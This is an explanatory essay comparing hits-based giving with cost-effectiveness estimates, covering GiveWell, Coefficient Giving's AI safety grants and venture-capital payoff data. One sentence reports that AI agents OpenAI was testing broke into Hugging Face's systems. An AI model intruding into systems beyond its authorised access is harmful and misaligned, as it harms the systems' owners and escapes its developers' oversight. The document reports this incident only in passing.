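# Hits-Based Giving and Cost-Effectiveness Estimates in Funding Speculative Research

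## What a research funder has to decide

Hits-based giving and cost-effectiveness estimation are two ways for a charitable funder to choose what to fund. A funder who practises hits-based giving backs work that will probably fail, believing that a few very large successes produce most of a portfolio's good, and relies on well-informed staff to spot potential successes. A funder who uses cost-effectiveness estimates calculates how much good each grant should do per dollar and funds those that meet a minimum. Much of the debate over the two methods developed within one small group of American organisations, and the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research now uses both.

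A funder has a fixed budget and more proposals than it can cover. Some of the proposals are for research, so neither the applicants nor the funder knows whether those ideas will work. The funder therefore needs a way to compare a project that will almost certainly do a modest amount of good with one that will probably do none but might do a great deal.

### Expected value

Expected value is the usual tool for that comparison. It is the sum of a grant's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A funder who follows expected value doesn't prefer safe or risky grants as such. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), illustrated the method in a 2016 essay with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing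 5,000 deaths. Its expected value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented, the same as the certain grant's, so both come to $2,000 per death prevented. Karnofsky counted them as equally promising.

Some people find this indifference odd and would rather prevent 500 deaths for certain. That preference makes sense for a household's own money, because an extra dollar matters less the more you have, so a sure $500 is usually worth more to a family than a one-in-ten chance of $5,000. The same reasoning doesn't apply well to preventing deaths, because the five-thousandth person saved has as much to lose as the first.

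Both procedures give the same answer on this pair. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* explains how the funder estimates good per dollar. In its version of the example, a near-certain return of 3,000 times the money spent and a 10% chance of 30,000 times both clear the funder's minimum of about 2,000. An experienced grantmaker (a staff member who investigates and recommends grants) would have nothing to add, because the probabilities and payoffs are given and only need to be multiplied.

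In practice, a funder doesn't know that the long shot has a 10% chance of success. If the true chance is 5%, the long shot prevents 250 deaths in expectation, and the certain grant is twice as good. At 20% it prevents 1,000 and becomes the better choice. Few people can intuitively distinguish a 5% chance from a 10% chance, and past results offer limited help. The probability of seeing exactly one success in twenty similar projects is about 27% if the true success rate is 10%, and about 38% if it is 5%. Twenty finished projects, which might take a decade to accumulate, would therefore barely help a funder tell the two rates apart. The size of the payoff is just as uncertain, and an error in estimating it distorts the comparison just as much.

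Karnofsky acknowledged this at the time, writing that a precise or even quantified estimate of expected value is often out of reach. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current statement of the approach, repeats the $1 million comparison but qualifies the 2016 position. The funder suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and failed bets can have real costs, so uncertainty can be a practical reason to choose the lower-risk grant even when the riskier one looks better on paper. The long shot is probably the worse grant if its 10% chance of success is an enthusiast's guess, though the two would be equal if that figure were accurate.

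### Two ways to act without the numbers

Hits-based giving relies on people's judgment to make up for the missing numbers. In Karnofsky's picture of the ideal grant, a trusted staff member who knows a field deeply is very excited about someone whose unusual approach few others appreciate, and can imagine it having a massive effect even though it probably won't. Open Philanthropy said it was willing to fund work more than 90% likely to fail, and to do so without strong evidence or expert agreement. As a rough substitute for a full list of probabilities, its staff were to ask how much good a project would do if it achieved all its aims, and how much harm it would do if it were misguided. This approach lets a funder use knowledge that is hard to write down, such as who is good or which idea the field dropped for a bad reason, but outsiders have trouble checking the decision. Karnofsky expected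 his organisation to look overconfident and underinformed to many people, and accepted some risk that they would be right.

Cost-effectiveness estimation replaces the missing numbers with guesses. An analyst lists the steps between the grant and the benefit, puts a probability on each, values the benefit in a common unit and divides by the cost. The analyst then compares the result with the bar, the minimum estimated good per dollar at which the funder will make a grant. Coefficient Giving's bar works out at roughly a year of healthy life for every $50. GiveWell (2026), a non-profit that recommends charities and grants mainly in global health, set its bar in May 2026 at six times the good done by giving cash to people in extreme poverty. Each guess is written down, so colleagues can dispute it. GiveWell calls these calculations the most important single input into its recommendations, but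 also calls the resulting numbers "extremely rough". Coefficient Giving adds that relying on models can lead funders to overvalue whatever is easy to measure, at the expense of things like basic research.

Hardly any funder uses only one of the two procedures. Coefficient Giving asks the staff who make its hits-based grants to forecast the odds of success and track those forecasts, and it holds their grants to a bar. GiveWell considers an organisation's track record when two estimates are close. The choice between the procedures matters when they conflict. A grantmaker who knows the field may be enthusiastic about a project that the best available calculation puts below the bar, or the calculation may look excellent but convince nobody who knows the field. The funder then has to follow one procedure over the other, and the one it usually follows is its real procedure.

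### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

The same people built organisations around each procedure. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 for donors like themselves, who, according to Open Philanthropy's *About Us*, were short on time and wanted highly evidence-backed charities. GiveWell looked for existing charities with enough empirical evidence to give a donor reasonable confidence of doing a lot of good per dollar. Karnofsky (2012), in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, reported that after more than three years of searching GiveWell had two top charities and did not expect to find more soon. Programmes with strong evidence clustered in global health and nutrition. He thought other sectors were very far from having meaningful data, perhaps because their results are inherently hard to measure rather than because of a lack of effort.

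GiveWell had already started to look elsewhere in 2011, when it set aside about a quarter of its research time for GiveWell Labs, a new arm that would consider any project in any sector. Donors had committed at least $1 million to it in advance (Karnofsky 2011, *Announcing GiveWell Labs*). The new arm was partly meant to suit donors who gave more than $1 million a year. They generally wanted to fund whole projects, so a list of charities that could absorb any sum was a poor fit for them (Karnofsky 2011, *Why GiveWell Labs?*).

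The criteria for the new arm came a month later and anticipated much of the later dispute. Karnofsky (2011), in *GiveWell Labs*, listed both a high likelihood of success and "upside", the potential for a project to go extremely well, and noted that the two would often conflict. Delivering insecticide-treated bed nets by established methods, for example, had little upside. He also rejected combining the two criteria by estimating each project's expected good and ranking projects by that figure, which he wrote was not a good way to maximise the good a funder actually does. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell to find the most good per dollar, and he still took expected value as the goal, but he doubted that explicit estimates were the best way to achieve it.

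GiveWell Labs worked with Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, set up in 2011 to give away their fortune. In August 2014 the partners renamed the project the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014), in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, said it was becoming "something extremely different" from GiveWell's search for evidence-backed charities. It legally separated from GiveWell in June 2017. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, wrote that one reason was GiveWell's reputation for thorough and fairly uncontroversial work, which he did not want the new organisation's more debatable bets to damage.

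Coefficient Giving worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures for most of its history, according to its *The Story Behind Our New Name*. The change of name on 18 November 2025 marked a push to advise other donors too. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion. Its split from GiveWell was amicable. Much of its money for global health goes to organisations GiveWell recommends, and Tuna sits on GiveWell's board while Hassenfeld sits on Coefficient Giving's (GiveWell, 2017, updated December 2025). Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, recalled in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he once expected the best grants to be either thoroughly studied or wildly speculative. He now thinks that grants between these extremes, such as policy advocacy and scientific research, can do as well.

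### Alignment research and the money behind it

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, is among the more speculative kinds of research. Some alignment failures can already be observed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and researchers could study what the agents had done and why. But many funders care most about preventing a catastrophe caused by far more capable systems, some of which nobody has built. If no catastrophe happens, nobody will be able to observe how close it came or whether a particular grant made the difference, and if one does happen, the information will come too late to use. A funder of bed nets can compare malaria deaths in districts with and without nets, but an alignment funder can't compare the world with a grant to the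 same world without it. Coefficient Giving accepts that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less illuminating for goals of this kind (its own example is reducing the risk of catastrophe from bioterrorism), and for these goals it relies on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against one another. Berger argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the enormous upside of such grants can more than make up for the lack of learning along the way. He may well be right, but this is a claim about expected value, and checking it would require the feedback these grants lack.

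The sums that depend on such judgments have grown fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations), and puts the funder on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, nearly matches the 2024 total. As recently as March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) said that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

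Other funders are much smaller, and their figures are rougher. According to public counts for 2025, Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises large donors, directed around $60 million to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave around $35 million, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, gave around $30 million. Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the total. That share may fall in 2026. Longview may direct as much as $350 million, based on extrapolations from the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, may give about $250 million under a programme that also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity.

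Berger expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that projection assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. Anthropic has since done so, according to Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen also suspects that the fortunes of Moskovitz and Tallinn already depend heavily on AI, in which case a crash in the value of AI companies would also shrink the budget for AI safety.

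Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, says staff time currently limits it more than money does, though it still expects to refuse many good proposals to protect its most important bets. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It took twelve days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Grantmakers cannot gather much evidence in twelve days about an institute that does not exist yet, so a decision that fast has to rest mostly on what they already knew about the people and the field.

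## How a hits-based grant is chosen

A hits-based funder picks a cause, hires somebody who knows the field well and relies on that person to find unusually able people. The funder then asks how well and how badly each project could turn out, approves the grant and mostly leaves the grantee alone. Karnofsky set out this procedure in his 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. Much of the essay concerns seven rules that he considered sound for many decisions but wrong for this kind of giving.

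### The seven rules he rejected

Karnofsky dropped any rule for choosing grants that would systematically discourage the best grants imaginable. His models for such grants were past successes such as the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill.

He would not demand strong evidence. Good evidence takes sustained, well-funded work to produce, so an idea that has it has usually attracted other funders already, and one more adds little. Nobody can run a test that reliably predicts the results of policy advocacy or scientific research. He would not look for a high probability of success either, since a funder without strong evidence can rarely justify calling a large benefit likely. This reasoning assumes that ideas with strong evidence attract enough funding. GiveWell's global health recommendations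 depend on some well-tested programmes still being underfunded, so the argument works better for research and advocacy than for giving in general.

He would not defer to experts or conventional wisdom, because ideas that most experts favour seldom lack support, and early work that changes experts' minds is a good candidate for a hit. But he considered it a bad sign if no experienced person in the field agreed with the funder. Where experts disagreed, he thought staff should learn enough to take a side.

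Karnofsky would not avoid controversial grants. He accepted that disagreement from intelligent, well-meaning people should lower a funder's confidence and that opposing campaigns can waste money by cancelling each other out, and he thought this gave some reason to prefer GiveWell's charities. But a grant that changes a social norm or a decision-maker's mind can have effects far beyond its size, and organised opposition is often the reason a cause lacks funders.

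Karnofsky did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing, because a grantmaker who has to defend each choice in public will start avoiding the ones that are hard to defend. His example was macroeconomic stabilisation policy, the effort to soften recessions, which he considered enormously important and neglected partly because outsiders find it hard to follow. Open Philanthropy therefore had some staff recommend grants in internal documents and others write the public version after the decision-makers had approved the main ideas. He wanted readers of the public version to learn the main pros and cons, the key premises, the process, and what they could do to reach a firm view. He accepted that many would finish it unsure whether the grant was a good one.

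Karnofsky wrote most about conflicts of interest and closed circles of like-minded people. Open Philanthropy hired specialists partly for their connections, so its grantmakers were sometimes friends with the people best placed to advise them or receive grants. Karnofsky shared a house with friends from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. If he had asked friends to recuse themselves, he would have lost some of the advice he valued most. He argued that a funder that expects a few projects to produce most of its impact would lose too much by excluding the people most likely to suggest those projects.

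He said that instead of recusing themselves, staff would tell decision-makers about their connections, look for the best counter-arguments, understand the main issues themselves where practical, ask how friendships might distort their view, and consult colleagues without such ties. These safeguards are all internal, and since August 2017 the organisation has not written publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it works with.

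The remaining rule was to avoid looking overconfident and underinformed. An important idea that few people appreciate will look like a bad bet to most observers, so a funder who worried about appearances would pass over the best ideas. Karnofsky distinguished a willingness to look this way from arrogance by whether a funder admits its doubts, learns the case against its own view, and refuses to deceive or coerce people for the cause. Outsiders can partly observe this behaviour.

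His test for rules counts the hits that a rule would block but leaves out the failures it would block, which also use up money. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, ten of which would be hits, and can afford 100. If it picks at random, it will fund one hit on average. Now suppose a rule screens out half of the hits and 90% of the failures. Five hits remain among 104 proposals, so a funder who picks 100 of those at random will fund nearly five hits on average, even though the rule blocks half of them.

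The result changes if the blocked hits are much larger than the ones that pass. If the blocked hits held nine-tenths of the total value, the funder would do slightly worse with the rule than without it. Karnofsky believed something like this, since he expected some of the best grants to look poor beforehand. He supported this with a handful of historical cases, but acknowledged that they might be affected by survivorship bias, because people remember famous successes and forget similar projects that failed. He also hoped that informed staff would choose far better than at random, and the better they choose, the less an extra rule can add.

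### From a cause to a grant

Karnofsky replaced these rules with seven working principles for telling good grants from bad ones. He warned that hits are rare and probably hard to predict.

Open Philanthropy first chose a cause, looking for importance (how much good progress on the problem would do), neglectedness (how little other funders are doing about it) and tractability (how feasible progress is). In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) raised the criticism that funders like Coefficient Giving don't invest in American democracy. Berger, the CEO, replied that it does spend on the United States, but that problems elsewhere have less support. Farm animal welfare also counted as neglected in 2016, when the largest advocacy groups had budgets of only a few million dollars a year.

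To judge whether an idea is neglected, staff should also know the other funders in a field and hesitate to fund anything that suits one of them. Otherwise the grant may provide money only slightly sooner than the other funder would have, or support something that funder rejected for good reason. Staff should be wary of claims that an idea lacks money when it matches conventional wisdom or serves a wealthy interest.

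A funder that looks for projects others have not supported will also find many that do not deserve support. Karnofsky addressed this with another of his principles, which was to understand a cause's issues, literature, organisations and people deeply. Open Philanthropy could do this by hiring a specialist or giving a generalist a lot of time. He wanted its grants to go to projects that excited exceptionally well-informed, well-connected and thoughtful people. Such people might see an idea's merit before it became obvious, and might also know why others had rejected it.

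The grantmaker then looks for people more than plans. Karnofsky preferred backing strong leaders with few or no conditions to paying unremarkable organisations to carry out a plan the funder liked. Like hiring a specialist, this leaves decisions to whoever knows the most.

Another principle is to consider the best and worst plausible cases. The funder uses the size of the best case as a rough measure of importance, and the worst case to decide how cautious to be and how much effort to put into counter-arguments. Karnofsky thought it worth aiming at goals that seem nearly impossible, because they are often more achievable than they first appear. Berger similarly describes the funder's early interest in AI as based on a low probability of a very big outcome.

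This shortcut leaves out the probability of the best case, which matters a lot when many proposals share the same one. Almost any alignment researcher could claim that their project would help prevent a catastrophe if everything went right. The best case can help a funder choose between alignment and some smaller problem, but it does little to rank alignment proposals against each other. For that, the funder has to rely on its view of the people and on how plausible each step looks.

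### Why Karnofsky wanted few people to decide

The last of the seven principles is to minimise the number of people who set strategy and make decisions. Karnofsky argued that a compromise between many people with very different perspectives will probably be reasonable and defensible, but will rarely have an extraordinary upside. He associated great upside with a distinctive view that someone has developed through long thought and can't fully explain to others.

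For example, five reviewers might score two projects out of ten. All five give the first a six. One gives the second a ten and the other four give it a three, for an average of 4.4. A committee that goes by the average funds the first project, and a funder that lets the enthusiast decide funds the second. The committee has rejected the better project if the ten reflects knowledge the other four lack, but it has prevented a bad grant if the enthusiast is simply mistaken. Karnofsky presented his view as a guess, and a funder can't tell from the scores alone which is the case.

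He also wrote that he would be more optimistic about a world where individuals pursue ideas they are excited about, and the better ideas gain support as their merit becomes clear, than about one where everybody agrees beforehand. This is an argument for having many people decide independently. It is weaker in a field where a single funder supplies most of the money, as Coefficient Giving did for AI safety in 2025. Letting one staff member decide there does bring in a more distinctive view, but an applicant whom that person turns down has few other funders to approach.

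In 2016, Open Philanthropy required both Cari Tuna and Karnofsky to sign off on grants. It eventually wanted the person who knew a cause best to decide its strategy and grants, so that Chloe Cockburn would largely determine the criminal justice work and Lewis Bollard the farm animal work. Tuna and Karnofsky asked many questions and challenged the arguments that seemed most doubtful, but never required staff to explain all of their thinking. They planned to scrutinize staff less as they came to trust them more.

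Because the funder prefers to attach few conditions to a grant, it can't easily redirect a grantee whose plans change after approval. Its main remaining influence is the decision whether to fund that grantee again.

### What the restatement of late 2025 changed

*Hits-Based Giving*, which Coefficient Giving published under its new name, keeps the core of the 2016 essay and some of its wording. It adds several requirements and omits some of the passages most likely to provoke critics.

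| Point | Karnofsky's 2016 essay | Restatement of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Strong evidence not required | Same, but grantees need clear goals and legible outputs |
| People | Strong leaders, few or no conditions | Strong records of execution or insight; nothing on conditions |
| Consensus | A compromise rarely has great upside | Same argument, with start-ups as the comparison |
| Odds of success | Best and worst cases stand in for probabilities | Same, plus forecasts that staff record and track |
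| Minimum return | Expected value "high enough" | A stated bar |
| Likely error | Some real risk of overconfidence | Models and intuitions probably too optimistic |
| Approval | Tuna and Karnofsky | Senior leadership, with discretion for experienced staff on some grants |
| Conflicts of interest | A long defence and a list of safeguards | No discussion |
| Written justification | Full justification not expected | No discussion |

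Most of the additions come from cost-effectiveness estimation. A grantmaker who says that a project clears the bar has made a cost-effectiveness estimate, however rough. Coefficient Giving says the bar helps when high uncertainty makes a decision difficult, because it gives a clear signal. That is true when all of a project's plausible returns fall on the same side of the bar. But if a grantmaker thinks a project might return 500 or 10,000 times the money spent, a bar of about 2,000 times doesn't help much with the decision.

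A grantmaker's confidence needs checking, which is one reason to record forecasts. Staff who assign a 10% chance to each of a series of projects can later see whether about one in ten succeeded, but only if the outcomes are known within a few years. They can test their calibration by forecasting whether a new institute will hire twenty researchers by a certain date, but not by forecasting whether it will reduce the risk of catastrophe.

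The funder's largest concession is that its estimates are probably too high. A funder that may choose the safer grant for this reason has partly retreated from the position Karnofsky took when he declined to seek a high probability of success.

The demand for clear goals is harder to reconcile with his own test. Coefficient Giving says that it won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. Some exploratory research would struggle to meet that condition, because the researchers don't yet know what they may find. The rule is less of a problem if "success" means producing outputs that others can examine, such as papers or tools. But it is then a weaker check, since a project can deliver everything it promised without bringing the final goal any closer.

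Coefficient Giving says one of its most consistent findings is that track records matter because past performance predicts future results. Its showcase grant funded the protein-design laboratory of David Baker, an established leader whose use of machine learning was still unproven. A good track record reduces the risk that a team can't carry out its plan. But choosing by track record favours people whom others have already recognised, whereas Karnofsky wanted grantmakers to find people with approaches that few others appreciate.

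The restatement includes some disappointments. Gene-drive research, which aims to fight malaria by spreading chosen genes through mosquito populations, has advanced the science but not yet saved lives, and Coefficient Giving's grantees never received most of the money they sought for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19. Coefficient Giving gives no count of its successes and failures, so a reader can't tell from these examples how often its bets pay off.

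The funder makes forecasts and sets a bar for its grants, but it has not agreed that a calculation should overrule an informed grantmaker. It says that it often defers to the staff who know a cause best, and it doesn't promise outsiders a written estimate for each grant.

### The procedure in 2026

Grant approval has become simpler over time. Under the late-2025 rules, senior leadership still had to approve recommendations, although experienced staff could approve some discretionary grants quickly, and one grant went from proposal to approval in three days. By September 2026, grants usually needed only one active approval besides the investigator's. Coefficient Giving had also removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the bar, so the bar now helps speed up easy approvals as well as rule out weak proposals.

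The one-person rule is close to the small number of deciders that Karnofsky wanted, but the reasons have changed. He expected scrutiny to fall as decision-makers came to trust particular members of staff. Coefficient Giving says it wants decisions closer to the grantmakers with the most context. It also says that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and it is hiring fast to relieve its shortage of staff time. New grantmakers won't have had long to earn the trust that Karnofsky described, and the funder doesn't distinguish between them and experienced colleagues in its account of the rule. It also doesn't explain what part other staff can play without actively signing. The only evidence outsiders have for the rule is the funder's own account.

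Outsiders can partly check the funder's statement that it approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute twelve days after a first conversation. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that at the end of July he was about to leave the University of Toronto to work on safety at OpenAI. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that he instead announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in the week of 10 September. Jackson's interview for the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, reports that the first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving and that the institute is still looking for other funders. These dates are consistent with a fast decision but can't confirm the twelve days, because outsiders don't know when the first conversation took place.

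The grant also shows the limits of a track record as evidence. Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, which is very strong evidence of insight. It is weak evidence that he can run an institute, or that pure mathematicians will make progress on AI safety. His co-founder, Andrew Critch, comes from an AI research centre at Berkeley, which helps with the second doubt. The institute's hiring goals will be easy to check. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, it aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to reach 30 to 100 by September 2027. Judging the research may be harder, since the institute plans to bypass academic peer review to publish quickly.

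The $160 million for Resolution, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, is more informative because Resolution has published its own account of it. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a base of $108 million and $52 million more that depends on Resolution's hiring success and how much computing power it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, and Resolution hopes to attract others once it has shown success with partly automated research.

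About a third of the money is therefore conditional, despite Karnofsky's preference. The conditions concern growth, and Resolution still chooses its own research. The base also includes a small budget with which Resolution can fund alignment research elsewhere, so the funder has delegated some of its grant selection to Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, one of the founders, was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Other founders come from that institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory, an area of mathematics, to alignment.

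It is less certain that Resolution meets the demand for a clear idea of success. It says the grant will either speed up progress towards alignment that people can trust with higher confidence, or uncover evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard. This is a sensible position for researchers, since a well-supported negative result is worth having. But because very different findings can count as success, the funder needs someone with enough expertise to judge the grant by the quality of the work.

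The funder and the grantee, Resolution, agree on the total, and Resolution supports the funder's claim of speed. But Resolution is hardly disinterested, since it depends on this one funder. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that the organisation had raised $160 million and was approaching 30 staff, but this repeats Resolution's own statement. Neither party's announcement includes the odds of success or the estimated good per dollar that the grantmakers worked with, which an outsider would need to check the grant against the bar.

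Larger grants to existing organisations depend more on their track record. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, received $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith, and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. Meanwhile, OpenAI had brought Redwood in to help analyse the attack on Hugging Face. This is some outside evidence of the laboratory's standing, and it is more useful than Berger's own judgement that the funder's early AI bets "have aged really well".

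In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, an open call for founders of new AI safety organisations, on the view that talent is the main constraint on progress. According to its *About Project Tailwind*, staff will also look for candidates through talent scouts, a bounty for referring successful founders, direct approaches and pitch days. Scouts and referrals tend to reach people the existing network already knows. The open call lets people outside that network apply, although the funder doesn't expect to answer every submission and automatically filters out proposals that its systems flag as AI-generated.

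Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes funding in stages. An individual or team can receive $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to launch and grow an organisation over 18 to 36 months. Established organisations and exceptional founding teams can ask for $20 million to $200 million or more. Promising candidates submit a proposal covering their record, relevant capabilities and vision, then have a short pitch meeting, after which the funder aims to decide quickly. Founders may propose an idea that isn't on the funder's list, and the funder expects the best founders to have strong opinions.

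Staging grants lets a funder learn about people before it commits much to them. The sum promised to Resolution would pay for 80 grants of the maximum size at the smallest stage, and Coefficient Giving could then add money to the few that went well. It makes both staged grants and large initial commitments, and says it wants to bet big from the start where it has high conviction.

It also says the largest Tailwind grants should have "a meaningful likelihood of success", which Karnofsky didn't ask for in 2016. Applicants can seek the next stage as soon as the work is going well, even after three months. But the funder warns founders that their final outcome is nearly impossible to measure, so its staff will have to decide what counts as "going well" based on what a team has produced by then.

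## Why a few successes can pay for many failures

Hits-based giving assumes that grants differ enormously in how much good they do. If a few grants do a hundred times as much good as the rest, the average good a funder's grants do depends mostly on how many of those few it funds. Failing less often would be the best strategy if successful grants all did about the same amount of good.

Suppose a cautious funder makes 100 grants of equal size. Eighty succeed and do 2 units of good each, and twenty do nothing, so the average is 1.6 units per grant. A bold funder also makes 100 grants of that size. Ninety do nothing, eight do 5 units each and two do 100 units each, for an average of 2.4. The bold funder does 50% more good despite failing far more often, but its lead depends on two grants. If one of them had failed, its average would have been 1.4, and if both had, 0.4. Statisticians call results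 like these skewed, because most are small and a few very large ones pull up the average.

Failing less often doesn't have to lower a funder's average. The CFA Institute (2026), an association of investment professionals, distinguishes between avoiding losses, which turns a venture capital fund's complete failures into modest successes, and increasing how often the fund makes 20, 50 or 100 times its stake. If twenty of the bold funder's failures each did 2 units of good instead, and it kept both of its big successes, its average would rise from 2.4 to 2.8. Caution lowers the average only if it also screens out the big successes, which Karnofsky expected it to do.

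### How skewed the measured payoffs are

Venture capitalists' payoffs are easier to measure than a charity's because investors know what they paid for shares in young companies and what they got back. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, examined American start-ups that received their first early-stage round between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment supplied about half of the gross return. The economists had to guess many of the final values. For example, they assumed that a company that had gone three years without new money was worth a quarter of its cost. They report that a wide range of other guesses gives similar results.

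The venture capitalist Seth Levine had accepted his industry's rule of thumb that a third of companies fail, a third return the money and a third do well. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) replaced this rule with data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures on more than 21,000 financing rounds. Nearly two-thirds had returned less than the investors put in. *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reported that a later run of the data gave similar results despite a booming market.

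*Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) uses records from Horsley Bridge, which has invested in hundreds of venture funds. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) uses eight data sets on inventions and innovations by companies and universities.

| Sample | Share that lost money | Largest successes | Their share of all returns |
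|---|---|---|---|
| US start-ups first funded 1985–2009 (Kerr and colleagues) | about 55% | 6% returned over 5 times the stake | about 50% |
| Eleven early-stage venture firms (Kerr and colleagues) | 64% | 8% returned over 5 times | about 60% |
| Financing rounds 2004–2013 (Levine) | 65% | 4% returned 10 times or more | not reported |
| Horsley Bridge's funds since 1985 (Dixon) | not reported as one figure | top 6% or so of investments | about 60% |
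| Eight sets of inventions and innovations (Scherer and Harhoff) | not reported | top 10% | 48% to 93% |

The four venture samples probably overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The range in the last row matters more for a research funder. A funder that missed the top tenth of projects got almost nothing where they produced 93% of the returns, but where they produced 48%, the remaining projects together returned more than the top tenth did. A funder can't assume that returns in its own field are as concentrated as in the 93% case.

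Skewed returns can also have a poor average. Lottery payouts are extremely skewed, and the average ticket loses money. Levine calculated that a $100 million fund whose 20 companies did exactly as well as the financing rounds in the data would get back about $206 million. That is roughly 10% a year before fees, which he thought poor for the risk. Nearly half of the $206 million would come from the most successful 4% of companies, which is less than one company in a fund of 20. If the fund missed that company, its investors would not get their money back after fees.

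Dixon reports that the best funds lost money on their investments more often than merely good funds, though the worst funds lost money most often. The best funds' big winners returned almost 70 times the amount invested, against about 20 times for good funds. Dixon works for a venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz, that has an interest in making losses look respectable. Ranking funds by their results also puts funds with one lucky, very large win at the top, so some of the difference comes from the sorting. Still, the pattern shows that a high failure rate is compatible with both excellent and terrible results.

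Kerr and colleagues compared start-ups that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997 with similar start-ups that didn't. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed companies had closed, against 66% of the others. Yet the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.6 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the survivors in the other group employed only two-thirds as many as theirs had. The economists caution that they can't separate the investors' skill at choosing companies from the help their money gave.

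Scherer and Harhoff concluded that many economic failures are not a reason to condemn a technology programme, and that a programme often needs a large number of projects before its funders can be fairly confident of a notable success. They also found that returns are so skewed that luck strongly affects the results of even a large portfolio, so a long track record may not show how well a hits-based funder chooses projects.

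### Four famous hits

Karnofsky drew much of his confidence from history. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Good Ventures funds, he said he had read roughly a hundred two-page accounts of philanthropic successes, looked for patterns, and then paid historians to check some of the more interesting ones (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring*). He called the case studies cherry-picked, but the size of some successes surprised him, and he came away thinking that a funder could fail nine times out of ten if the tenth grant succeeded on that scale.

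His 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy cited the American conservative legal movement as well as the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill. He noted that he had picked all three for the size of their effects, whether or not those effects were good. Coefficient Giving's current list replaces the legal movement with the polio vaccine and adds the funder's own grant to David Baker's laboratory. For each case, a prospective funder would want to know how much the original funder knew, whether anyone else would have paid, and how many similar projects failed.

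The Green Revolution was a large rise in harvests in poor countries that followed the breeding of better crops. The Rockefeller Foundation began paying for this research in the 1940s, when few donors cared about poverty abroad. It could reasonably expect some improvement, though not on this scale, because American breeders had already transformed maize by developing hybrids and then adapting them region by region. Much the same approach worked for wheat and rice elsewhere. Karnofsky's claim that the Green Revolution saved over a billion people from starvation comes from Wikipedia. Even if that figure is right, the credit doesn't belong to one funder. Rockefeller's early funding may have determined when the change came, but international donors have since put about $60 billion, in present value, into the research centres that carried on the work.

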